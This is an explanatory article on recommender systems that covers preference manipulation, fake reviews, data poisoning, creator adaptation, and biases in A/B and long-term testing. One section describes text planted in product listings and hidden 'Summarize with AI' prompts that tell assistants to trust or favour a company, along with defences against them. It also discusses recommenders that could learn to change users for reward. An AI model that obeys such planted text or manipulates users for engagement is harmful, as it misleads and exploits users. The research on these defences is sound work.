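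In practice, this approach also depends on a good model of users. Over more than one step, experiments alone cannot separate the effect that passes through a person's preferences from other effects, so engineers need a simulation or further assumptions about how preferences would have developed.

Someone must also decide which paths to block. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate but allow the system to build loyalty, because they consider it legitimate to keep users through good service. For a compulsive gambler, however, returning more often may be the main harm.

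### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to make the system myopic, so that it isn't rewarded for later clicks it gains by changing the user. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, the myopic system got 24% less engagement than reinforcement learning when neither was penalised. It moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why researchers have disagreed about this remedy. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and discourages influence whose benefit comes late. But it also makes the system ignore later losses caused by influence. Suppose people click on 40% of honest clips and 60% of misleading ones, but after one misleading clip they click on only 30% of clips of either kind. Over ten clips, starting with a misleading one yields 0.6 + 9 ×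 0.3 = 3.3 clicks, while showing only honest clips yields 4.0. A system that considers only the next click starts with the misleading clip, while one that plans for all ten does not. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The researchers also prove a result for a simplified case in which the user has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the changed user yields a higher average reward than the unchanged user ever could, changing them is always optimal over a long enough horizon. The user whose click rate rises from 40% to 50% meets this condition.

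A system that optimizes over a short horizon also sacrifices things that take time to become valuable. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes work at Spotify on podcast recommendations, where the outcomes that matter unfold over weeks or months.

### Which changes are bad?

All these remedies require a view about which influence is acceptable. Teachers, friends and novels also change people's preferences, and people don't usually call that manipulation.

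Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical system that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob would rate the first showing at −100 but, once converted, would rate each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Bob would be grateful for the conversion afterwards, even though it would have appalled him beforehand.

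We cannot tell from the numbers which Bob is right. The ratings could be identical if the content were piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, and many people would approve. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective. They compared eight objectives and found flaws in all of them. Five of these objectives show the range.

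| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to change people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if the final person approves |
| The person at the start | The system may resist later changes of mind |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping people improve beyond that |
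| Every version of the person the system could produce | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |

Respecting someone's starting preferences can also lead to unwelcome change. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

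Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome from unwelcome changes in users' preferences, and that we also need to know which preferences people want to have. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because they feel they are missing out. A recommender that gradually changed this taste would help them. Someone else may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and strengthening that taste would go against their wishes.

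People also care how a change comes about. They may welcome an interest that grew out of their own reading but object to the same interest if a company had deliberately cultivated it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people about an item's likely effects before showing it, much as film ratings warn about content. It could also show people what it has inferred about them and ask whether they agree. If someone's behaviour suggests a taste for 1970s musicals and they reject that description, the system could treat the behaviour as an anomaly.

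This would work better for occasional decisions than for a feed of several hundred posts a day. A useful warning would also require reliable forecasts of how each item changes people. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system might first change which preferences people want to have, and then change their preferences with their apparent consent.

Users can also protect their original preferences by sometimes deliberately ignoring recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models this behaviour, whereas earlier models assumed that users consume and absorb everything recommended to them. This resistance would make it harder for a system to gain from a polarising phase. But users can resist only the influence they notice, and they can easily miss a slow drift in their preferences.

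### Side effect or learned strategy?

No public study appears to have shown that a deployed recommender learned to change its users because doing so increased its reward. The direct demonstrations are all simulations, and their designers chose the rules by which users change. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

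Some of the conditions for a recommender to learn to change its users already exist. Chen and colleagues reported that YouTube has used reinforcement learning in its live recommender, and Spotify's researchers have worked on planning horizons of weeks and months. Engagement is a common reward. It remains unknown whether recommendations change people strongly and predictably enough for a system to learn from the effect, and whether any system has done so.

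The sleep-reminder campaign is the closest evidence from a live platform, but it shows a side effect rather than user tampering. Company staff chose to promote the clips, and on Luo and colleagues' account the recommender only adapted to users' response. It would have been user tampering if the recommender had learned that reminders lead to more viewing and started showing them for that reason. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use carefully designed campaigns to uncover hidden tastes. If a platform repeated whichever campaigns raised viewing most, its staff would be selecting for influence on users even though the software was not.

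A side effect can harm people as much as a learned strategy, but the remedies differ. A path-specific objective or a shorter horizon removes the reward for influencing users, but does little about drift that happens without that reward. Screening out harmful items or limiting how often the system repeats a subject can reduce harm from either cause. A learned strategy is also likely to become more effective as the system gets better at planning.

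To tell them apart, a platform could train two versions of its recommender on the same data, one with credit for later rewards and one without. In a small trial, it could then look for cases where only the long-horizon version shows users unappealing items, and those users then click more on something else. This pattern alone would not be proof, because exploration also shows users low-scoring items. But exploration should fade once the system knows a person's tastes, whereas the polarising phase in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation began at about that point.

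The platform would also need to measure preferences separately, for example with surveys before and after. Ashton and Franklin point out that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to act in ways that raise its reward.

Outside researchers cannot run such a trial without access to a platform's training process. A negative result would also apply only to the version tested. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign that it has done so. A system may therefore fail to learn a way of influencing users that raises its reward, then learn it after an upgrade, even though the reward function has not changed.

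## Fake accounts, and sellers, creators and users who adapt

A recommender learns from what accounts do, so anyone who controls enough accounts can change what it learns. Suppose a kettle has twenty ratings that average 3.0 stars, and its seller adds five invented 5-star ratings. The average rises to (20 × 3.0 + 5 × 5.0) / 25 = 3.4. With 2,000 honest ratings averaging 3.0, the same five would raise it only to 3.005. New products have few ratings, so they are the easiest to promote this way. An early boost can outlast the fake ratings, because a product near the top of the page also gets more real clicks and sales.

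Fake clicks, follows and purchases work in the same way. The log records each action and the account that took it, but not the reason for it.

### Fake reviews on Amazon

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, measured how bought reviews affect real sales. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offer shoppers compensation for positive reviews. Over nine months, they identified about 1,500 products in these groups, many of which already had plenty of reviews and high ratings.

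Once a seller started recruiting, the weekly average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. The products also moved up substantially in Amazon's search results. The rise in ratings began to fade after two weeks, but the products kept their new search positions for several weeks. Sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week.

Many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not explain all of that increase. To isolate the reviews' effect, the researchers used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Some sellers happened to buy reviews just before or during the purge. Products whose sellers bought reviews at other times improved their sales rank by about 16% relative to those sellers' products.

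After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, average ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks, and one-star reviews became more common. He and colleagues conclude that sellers mostly use fake reviews to promote poor products. Some of the one-star reviews may instead come from buyers who were misled into expecting an excellent product and got an ordinary one.

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, modelled the wider market around a similar set of products. They estimated that fake reviews raised the median manipulator's price by $0.23 and lowered the median honest product's price by $0.06. The net loss to shoppers was about $0.24, or 1% of the median price. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* adds that manipulators sold 27.2% more units and honest sellers 4.4% fewer. Shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common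 fake reviews were but could not tell which products had them, even after reading the reviews.

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* reports a much larger estimate from an experiment with 10,000 people in the UK. Participants chose among five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon, and fake reviews cost them about $0.12 for every dollar spent. Prices were fixed in the experiment, whereas in the market model honest sellers cut prices, which offsets some of the harm. Teaching people about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44%.

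How much a shop gains by removing fake reviews is unclear. In the 2024 version of their study, Gandhi and colleagues found that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it eliminated fake reviews and the mistrust they cause. The revised version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Because the finding reversed between versions, it is a weak basis for predicting what Amazon will do. UCLA Anderson Review also reports that removing fake reviews quietly is the worst policy for short-run revenue, because it ends the manipulators' inflated sales without giving shoppers a reason to trust ratings more.

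The trade in fake reviews is still large. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews and found that more than one in ten of the reviews it received last year were fake, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). That figure can include only the fakes it caught. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for a Canadian campaign group, describes markets for fake Amazon and Google reviews that operate openly, often on Facebook. In November, Singapore's consumer watchdog acted against a provider that had used generative AI to write reviews for about 100 businesses and paid people recruited on Telegram to post them, according to Legal 500's *Singapore's Watchdog Takes Action Against Fake Review Provider And 45 Businesses* (2026).

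A shop's own software can also amplify fake reviews. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* finds that after Amazon introduced AI-written review summaries, products more likely to have fake reviews rose about 20% in the sales rankings, while products sold by Amazon itself fell about 10%. The paper suggests that this happens because the summaries pick out keywords, which fake reviews often contain. The study inferred which products had fake reviews, so some of the shift may reflect other differences between the two groups.

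### Fake profiles in systems that compare users

Many recommenders predict what a person will like from the behaviour of similar people. Suppose a system predicts a user's rating of a film by averaging the ratings of the ten most similar accounts, and the result is 3 stars. If fake accounts that rate the film 5 stars take three of the ten places, and the other seven still average 3, the prediction rises to 3.6. Three ratings would hardly change the film's public average, but they can change what the system shows to the people the fakes resemble. Researchers call this data poisoning, which means corrupting training data to change what a model learns.

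One defence is to look for accounts that act together. Two people who each review 20 products chosen at random from a million will have 0.0004 products in common on average, so two accounts that share eight are worth investigating. A detector has to allow for bestsellers, which many honest people review. This approach has become more useful now that language models can write fresh reviews for almost nothing, because sellers still need accounts to post them. UCLA Anderson Review mentions a test in which a detector aimed at reviewers was 93% accurate. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the reviews were fake. If 10% were, a detector that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate.

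*RecAD* (2023) compared several fake-account detectors on five standard attacks. One caught about 90% of the fake accounts, and about 10% of the accounts it flagged were real. Another caught 63%, and 28% of the accounts it flagged were real. Each performed about equally well against all five attacks, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the detector and designs around it.

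A second defence, robust training, trains the model on deliberately altered data so that tampering affects it less. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tested two versions of robust training and a method that removes suspected fakes, all on film ratings. All three defences weakened every attack, but by widely varying amounts. Removing suspected fakes cut the effect of one attack by only 5%, while one version of robust training cut the effect of another attack by 39%.

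A third defence limits what each account can do. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) sets a defender against an active attacker, with limits on the number of fake accounts and the number of ratings from each. With 50 accounts and 20 ratings each, the attacker can add at most 1,000 ratings. However, researchers can test a defence only against the attacks they think of trying.

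*PORE* (2023) instead provides a provable guarantee. It trains many recommenders on random subsets of users and combines their votes. If each subset holds 200 users out of 10,000, and an attacker adds ten fakes, about 82% of the subsets contain no fakes. For a given number of fakes, the method calculates how many of a user's recommendations no attack could remove, even if each fake account rates as many items as it likes, so the guarantee also covers attackers who adapt to the defence. It weakens quickly as the fakes multiply. With 100 of them, only about 13% of the subsets would contain none, so a platform that relies on such a guarantee still has to make accounts hard to create in bulk. Each recommender in this example also learns from just 2% of the users, which will usually make it less accurate.

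### Text written to sway a language model

A seller may not need fake accounts to influence a recommender built on a language model. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardAgent* that these recommenders base their choices mainly on item titles and descriptions, which sellers write. Older systems used this text to supplement data on behaviour. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) notes that attacks through text need few resources, require no knowledge of the model's internals and often work on other models too. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of adding a sentence that calls an item the most popular choice. A model may treat such a sentence as evidence, though a careful shopper would probably ignore it.

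Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, measured how far text added to an item can move it in a ranking. A language model ranked ten candidates for each query, either Amazon products or web passages, and the researchers tried to promote the one that came last in the original list. Without manipulation, that item reached the top three for 16.5% of queries. Adding text that presented reasoning in favor of the item raised this to 47.0%, and adding invented testimonials raised it to 66.7%. A car hose moved from tenth place to first. The ranker was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so current models may respond differently.

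The effect can be much smaller in absolute terms. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that an attack increased a beauty product's exposure about 3.9 times, but only from roughly 1 in 10,000 users to 4 in 10,000. Moving a product into the top ten of a large catalogue is harder than moving it up a list of ten.

Companies are already trying to influence AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking the button sends the assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These counts do not show how often the assistants complied.

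SCI-Defense uses a language model to score each listing on five persuasive devices, including false urgency, attacks on named competitors and a story that leads to a verdict. Two simpler checks look for garbled text and exaggerated relevance. The system moves any flagged listing to the bottom of the ranking. It caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the testimonials, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. It also blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. On web passages, it caught only 50% of the reasoning texts.

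A low rate of false alarms can still affect many sellers. If 100 out of 10,000 listings are manipulative, a system with these rates would catch about 93 of them and demote about 119 honest ones. Each flag comes with a reason that an honest seller can contest. Rewriting or shortening every listing before ranking blocked a similar share of attacks but did more harm to honest sellers. Between 4.0% and 4.5% of honest items lost a top-three place, compared with 0.6% under SCI-Defense.

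Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the defence. A seller who knew about it could avoid the five devices, and the researchers found that their method fails on listings that exaggerate their relevance without arguing for anything. GuardAgent rewrites its own detection rules after comparing pairs of honest and manipulative texts and reviewing its mistakes in batches, which helped it recognise attacks it had not seen before. But this learning requires labels showing which text is manipulative, and a shop often won't have them. The attackers in its threat model probe the recommender rather than the detector. Of the defences described here, only PORE has a guarantee that holds however the attacker responds, and that guarantee covers fake accounts, not persuasive text.

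### Creators learn what the ranking rewards

Most people who adapt to a ranking are not cheating. Suppose a creator makes equal numbers of calm and angry videos, and the ranking gives each angry video three times as many views as each calm one. Angry videos then get 75% of the views. If the creator responds by making 80% of the videos angry, that share rises to 92% with no change to the ranking formula. A follower who switches to a reverse-chronological feed avoids the extra promotion, but 80% of the creator's videos in that feed are still angry.

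Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how ranking changes what people post. Experiments on whether ranked feeds change political opinions have had mixed results. Clementson's explanation is that ranking may do little to persuade any one reader in the short term but still do serious damage because people learn from it what to post. An experiment that changes the feed for only some users would miss most of this damage, because both groups' feeds draw on posts by the same creators.

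The article is a commentary and presents no new data. European parties told Facebook that they had become more negative after its 2018 change, which fits the argument but is only testimony. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, come closer to causal evidence. They argue that likes teach people to share whatever attracts attention, accurate or not, and report that adding a reward for accuracy reduced misinformation while maintaining engagement. This supports the claim that feedback shapes what people share, but they did not measure how a ranking formula on a live platform changes the work of professional creators, who have money at stake and may respond more strongly.

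Creators respond to what they believe the ranking rewards, and they may be wrong. According to earlier research reviewed in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), some creators think algorithms favour provocative content and adjust their work accordingly, and some think toxic comments help too. The paper sets out to test whether creators expect more visibility from replying to hate speech than from deleting it. If they do, a ranking that gives replies a high weight could lead creators to leave abuse on the page, even if replying adds very little reach.

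The ranking also affects who keeps posting. Suppose a pottery teacher needs 4,000 views per video to make the work worthwhile and currently gets 4,500. If the platform moves 1,000 of those views to a more popular channel, the teacher stops, and viewers lose all of the teacher's future videos, not just a few recommendations. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models this kind of threshold. In the model, when creators have information that the platform lacks, they put in less effort, fewer of them remain viable, and whole categories can disappear. The model does not show how often this happens, and a platform's engagement data would be a poor guide because it doesn't cover videos that were never made.

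### Users who train their feeds

Users adapt as well. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. With a sample this small, the share among similar users could be anywhere from 23% to 42%. Some users do this in organised campaigns to promote authors or creators whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

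Fedorova and colleagues use a mathematical model to show when such campaigns work. The recommender in their model keeps the strongest patterns in people's ratings and discards the rest. If 900 people all like the same 100 popular books, and each rating counts as 1, the strength of that pattern is √(900 × 100) = 300. If 100 other people all like the same 25 niche books, the strength of theirs is √(100 × 25) = 50. A system that discards everything below 60 will recommend popular books to both groups. If enough mainstream readers also rate a niche book highly, they can raise the second pattern's strength above 60, and the minority starts to get books it likes. If the mainstream readers overdo this, the campaign backfires because the system wrongly treats them as niche readers.

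The campaign can also benefit the platform, even when its members mean it as a protest, because the platform gains engagement and better recommendations. In simulations on data from Goodreads, a site for readers, campaigns significantly improved recommendations for the targeted niche readers and hardly changed overall accuracy. But the researchers assumed that 80% of mainstream readers would take part, which no real campaign is likely to achieve.

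A campaign of this kind looks much like a ring of fake accounts to a detector, because in both cases many accounts suddenly favour the same few items. Checking that each account belongs to a real person would in principle separate the two, but this fails when sellers pay real people to post.

Steering one's own feed is harder for people whose habits conflict with their goals. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective behaviour. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The person's reflective side decides whether to start listening, and the impulsive side decides for how long. If the person would listen to the singer for 20 minutes and to calm music for 5, a system that maximises listening time will keep suggesting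 the singer unless the person refuses those suggestions more than three times out of four.

Each time the person refuses, they give up something enjoyable. Suppose the singer is worth 1 per suggestion and calm music 3, and the system switches only after five refusals. Over n suggestions, always accepting the singer yields n, while refusing until the system switches yields 3(n − 5), which is better only if n is at least 8. Someone who thinks fewer than eight suggestions ahead will accept the singer. Shirali proves that a critical horizon of this kind exists in the full model, where it also depends on how other users behave. People who actually prefer the singer make the default harder to change.

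A small, deliberate signal can shorten that horizon. If one press of a "not interested" button were enough to make the system switch, and pressing it lowered the person's utility by 0.5, the person would gain after two suggestions. The button has to be slightly inconvenient, because an effortless signal is weaker evidence of how much someone minds. This works only if the platform responds to the signal, and the theory assumes it responds in the way that maximizes its own engagement.

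*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models users who resist recommendations by lowering their chance of clicking each time their opinion has moved too far from where it started. If the chance starts at 80% and halves each time, it falls to 5% after four cuts. These users give up nearly everything the feed offers, so the policy suits only people who care a great deal about keeping their opinions. It also can't block indirect influence, because friends who keep clicking will pass on what they have absorbed.

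### Holidays, news and automated traffic

The data can also shift when nobody is trying to influence the system. A shopper who buys three toys for nieces in December may be shown toys until spring. If the recommender halves a purchase's weight every 30 days, the three toys together count as 0.375 of a purchase after 90 days. They would make up 16% of the shopper's profile alongside two new purchases at full weight.

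A platform can detect a sudden shift by comparing predictions with results. If a well-calibrated model predicts 5,000 clicks from 100,000 showings, chance alone will rarely move the total by more than about 140, so 5,600 clicks is a clear warning. Engineers then need to find the cause, because the right response depends on it. Christmas shopping is real but temporary, so they might rely more on data from last December. After an earthquake, yesterday's interests are a poor guide, so the system should learn from the last hour. Clicks from bots should not enter the training data. Until the engineers know the cause, they can hold back the suspicious data and return to an earlier version of the model or a simple list of popular items.

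Mistaking people for bots also causes harm. TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026) reports that Amazon's safeguards against automated copying of its pages have stopped some real shoppers from seeing reviews. The restrictions began appearing late last year, and Amazon confirmed that the safeguards can catch genuine customers. If a shop also left these customers out of its training data, its recommender would learn less about people who browse in unusual ways.

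## Testing a changing system from inside the platform

Platforms usually compare two recommenders with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one or the other and compares the results after a week or two. The comparison is fair only if one group's experience doesn't affect the other's, which isn't the case when a recommender learns from both groups.

Suppose an old system would earn clicks on 10.0% of showings if it served everyone, and a new one would earn 11.0% because it shows more unfamiliar items. During the test, both train on pooled data. The old system rises to 10.6% because it now has data on the unfamiliar items the new one showed. The new system reaches only 10.8% because half of its training data comes from the old one's choices. The test measures a gain of 0.2 percentage points, although switching everyone to the new system would gain 1.0.

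Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this "symbiosis bias", a form of interference in which one experimental group affects the other. They found signs of it on a recommender with millions of users, in a test that boosted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with recent content rose more in those whose tastes were closer to the boosted countries' tastes. The shared model had probably learned from responses in the boosted countries which new items were good.

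This correlation isn't proof, because countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not fully rigorous. In their simulations, where they knew the true answer, the worst estimates of how often users took up recommendations were nearly ten times too high. But the simulated recommenders included a random one and one with perfect knowledge of users' tastes, and these differ from each other far more than two versions of a commercial system do.

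### When the worse system wins

Underestimating a gain matters less if the better system still comes out ahead. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when this happens for bandit algorithms. A test with shared data still picks the better algorithm on average if the other performs worse because it explores too much, but it picks the wrong one if the other performs worse because it explores too little.

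Researchers use the term "greedy" for systems like the earlier one, which always showed the item with the better record and got stuck on one with a 50% click rate instead of one with 60%. A second system shows a random item on 10% of showings, soon identifies the better item, and gets a click rate of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 55 = 59.5%. When each system runs alone, the exploring system's click rate is 9.5 points higher. In a test where they share data, the greedy system identifies the better item from the other's exploration, always shows it, and gets 60%. Its click rate is half a point higher because only the other system still shows random items. If the platform then launches the greedy system for everyone, no system will be exploring when the next new items arrive.

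Platforms often launch the winner of a test in stages, and Li and colleagues propose using those stages as a check. If average results across all users get worse as the apparent winner serves more of them, it probably depended on the other system's exploration. But a seasonal fall in clicks could produce the same pattern. The proofs also assume a fixed set of items, each equally appealing to every user, so they show how a test can pick the wrong system but not how often commercial tests do.

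### Keeping the two systems apart

One remedy is to train each system only on its own group's responses. Neither system then benefits from data the other collected, but both have less data. In the first example, halving the data might lower the old system to 9.8% and the new one, which needs more data, to 10.4%. The test would show a gain of 0.6 points, closer to the true gain but still too low.

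The error can be larger if the new system serves only 1% of users, because it learns from far less data than the old one. A platform can compare these users with an equally small group served by a separately trained copy of the old system, and leave everyone else out of the comparison. This makes the comparison more even, but both systems are still short of data. The platform also has to train and store extra copies of its models, which is expensive when it runs many tests at once. *BAFF* (2026) describes the same dilemma in advertising auctions, where only the winning bid leaves a record. Separating the logs avoids the bias that comes from pooling them, but leaves too little data.

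A stricter design, which Su and colleagues used to test exploration, divides the items as well as the users. People then have fewer items to choose from, which may hurt one system more than the other. In Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, this design removed more bias than separating the data alone, although the results varied with the recommenders they compared.

A platform can instead assign each cluster of similar users, such as a country, to one system. Each system then has the full catalogue and learns mainly from people like those it serves. Some influence still passes between clusters, and the results are less precise because a test on 40 countries has only 40 units to assign at random, however many people live in them. In the simulations, clustering removed the least bias of the three designs, but it was the only one that didn't introduce a new bias in the opposite direction.

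*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes weighted training, which keeps all the data but gives each record a different weight in each system's training. Suppose a video app gives each system half its users. Long videos make up 20% of what the old system shows and 60% of what the new one shows, so they make up 40% of the pooled log. The new system produces three-quarters of the long-video records but only half of all records, so each long-video record gets a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 when the new system trains and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 when the old one does. Long videos then count for 0.4 × 1.5 = 60% of the new system's training data and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the old one's, which matches what each system shows.

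The method is related to inverse propensity weighting. Because both systems use all the records, their estimates are less noisy than they would be with separate logs. In practice, the platform needs another model to estimate the probability that each system produced a given record, and any errors in that model distort the weights. Brennan and colleagues suggest these probabilities may be hard to estimate.

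Finally, a platform could switch everyone back and forth between the systems. This avoids mixing the groups, but a shopper may buy on Tuesday what the other system recommended on Monday.

### Effects that take months

Even without interference, a test shows only what happens while it runs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Each typically lasts three days to three months, but the platforms care about results over quarters or years.

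People may use a new feature more at first because it is new, which is called a novelty effect. When Pinterest introduced badges, for example, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) explains that with a primacy effect, engagement grows as people adopt the change. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion each day, a one-week test captures 15% of the final effect and a two-week test captures 28%.

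Google's search advertising team developed an influential way to measure how users' behavior changes. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied "ads blindness", in which people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. Suppose showing more ads immediately raises clicks on them by 10%, but users gradually become 15% less likely to click, with a loss of 15% × (1 − e^(−t/60)) after t days.

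| Time since the change | Loss from user learning | Net change in ad clicks |
|---|---|---|
| First day | About 0% | +10% |
| 14 days | 3.1% | +6.6% |
| 90 days | 11.7% | −2.8% |
| Eventually | 15% | −6.5% |

A two-week test would recommend the extra ads, and a three-month test would reject them.

Seasonal swings and other updates can easily hide such a slow change. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore ended the test by showing both groups identical ads for a while. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier. To get results sooner, they also gave the new treatment to a fresh random set of users each day, for that day only. These users saw the same kind of ads as people who had been in the test for months, so a difference between the two groups reflected their different histories.

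People's willingness to click rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google used the findings to cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, and reported that users and the business benefited. The team identified users by browser cookies, which many people delete, so the users it could follow for months may have been unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicted the effects well, and that there is no reason it would predict a bias in cookies.

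This method is harder to use on a recommender because, when both groups return to the same ranking system, it has already learned different things about each group. As with the sleep-reminder campaign, a lasting difference between the groups might come from a change in the users or in the system.

### Holdouts and reversals

A long-term holdout is a small group of users that a platform shields from changes for months or years. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook has a holdout group that sees none of the features under test, so the company can measure the combined effect of many experiments.

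Most experts at the workshop thought long-run effects rarely point in the opposite direction from short-run ones. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find an experiment in which a significant result had later become significant in the other direction. But Sigerson and colleagues also list several reversals.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Time spent fell | Higher than the control group after a year |
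| Facebook removed some ranking penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher than a holdout group after three months |

Meta's own account of the notifications test, in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), suggests that people who were sent fewer notifications eventually opened the app more often on their own.

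All three changes affected how much low-value material people received, and the experts said reversals are more common when a change affects content quality. Short tests are therefore least reliable for some of the changes most likely to improve a feed. The evidence that reversals are rare also comes from an unrepresentative set of experiments, because teams usually stop a test early if the results look very bad or very good.

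Holdouts also have drawbacks. They deny some people improvements and require engineers to maintain an old version of the product. When a platform keeps adding changes, the holdout measures their combined effect but not the effect of each one. The holdout also stops representing the old system if its old ranking formula uses a model that learns from everyone, including people who use the new system.

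### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Since few experiments can run for a year, platforms try to predict the final result. A surrogate index is a formula that predicts a late outcome from early behaviour. Suppose past data give

active days in month three = 4 + 1.0 × (active days in the first two weeks) + 0.2 × (hours watched in the first two weeks)

In a new test, a ranking change leaves active days at 8 but raises hours watched from 10 to 11. The index rises from 14.0 to 14.2, so the predicted long-run gain is 0.2 active days.

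This prediction relies on two assumptions. Surrogacy means that people with the same early behaviour have the same expected later behaviour, whichever system they use. Comparability means that the relationship between early and later behaviour is the same in the new test as in the past data.

A ranking change can easily violate surrogacy. If the extra hour comes from sensational clips that people tire of by the third month, it doesn't predict loyalty as an hour of a favourite series would. The new ranking also stays in place after the first two weeks and keeps affecting people in ways the early data can't show. As with Pinterest's saved Pins, past data can mislead too, because people with more free time both watch more and stay longer.

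Teams can also game the index without meaning to. One expert at the workshop imagined a platform that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts engagement on day 60 as it did before.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, looked for violations of both assumptions in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If the assumptions held and the relationships were linear, the effect of a change would follow the same trend over time as the outcome. The trends differed, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 1 time in 40,000. The relationship between early and late effects also varied between experiments. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 comparisons, it differed significantly between the experiments most similar to the one in question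 and the rest.

Hartog and colleagues treat each past experiment as one data point and learn directly how early effects turn into late ones, using only the experiments most like the new one. If similar changes with early gains of 1%, 2% and 3% ended with gains of 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, a new change with an early gain of 2.4% should end at about 1.2%. They used the first 20 days of data to predict effects on day 55. They report better predictions than simpler methods, but they had only group averages, not data on individual users, so they couldn't compare their method directly with a standard surrogate index.

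This approach needs many finished long experiments, which few platforms have, and chance can distort the results. If random assignment happens to put slightly keener users in one group, both the early and the late results will look better for that group, even if the change did nothing. Across many experiments, this makes early gains seem to predict late ones. Sigerson and colleagues describe correcting for this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. In their theory, Hartog and colleagues instead assume that the experiments are large enough for this noise to be negligible.

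### How often the forecast leads to the right decision

A biased forecast may still lead to the right decision. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared a surrogate index's predictions, based on 14 days of data, with the results on day 63 in 200 Netflix tests covering 1,098 versions of the product. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. In identifying changes worth launching, however, the index had 79% precision and 65% recall.

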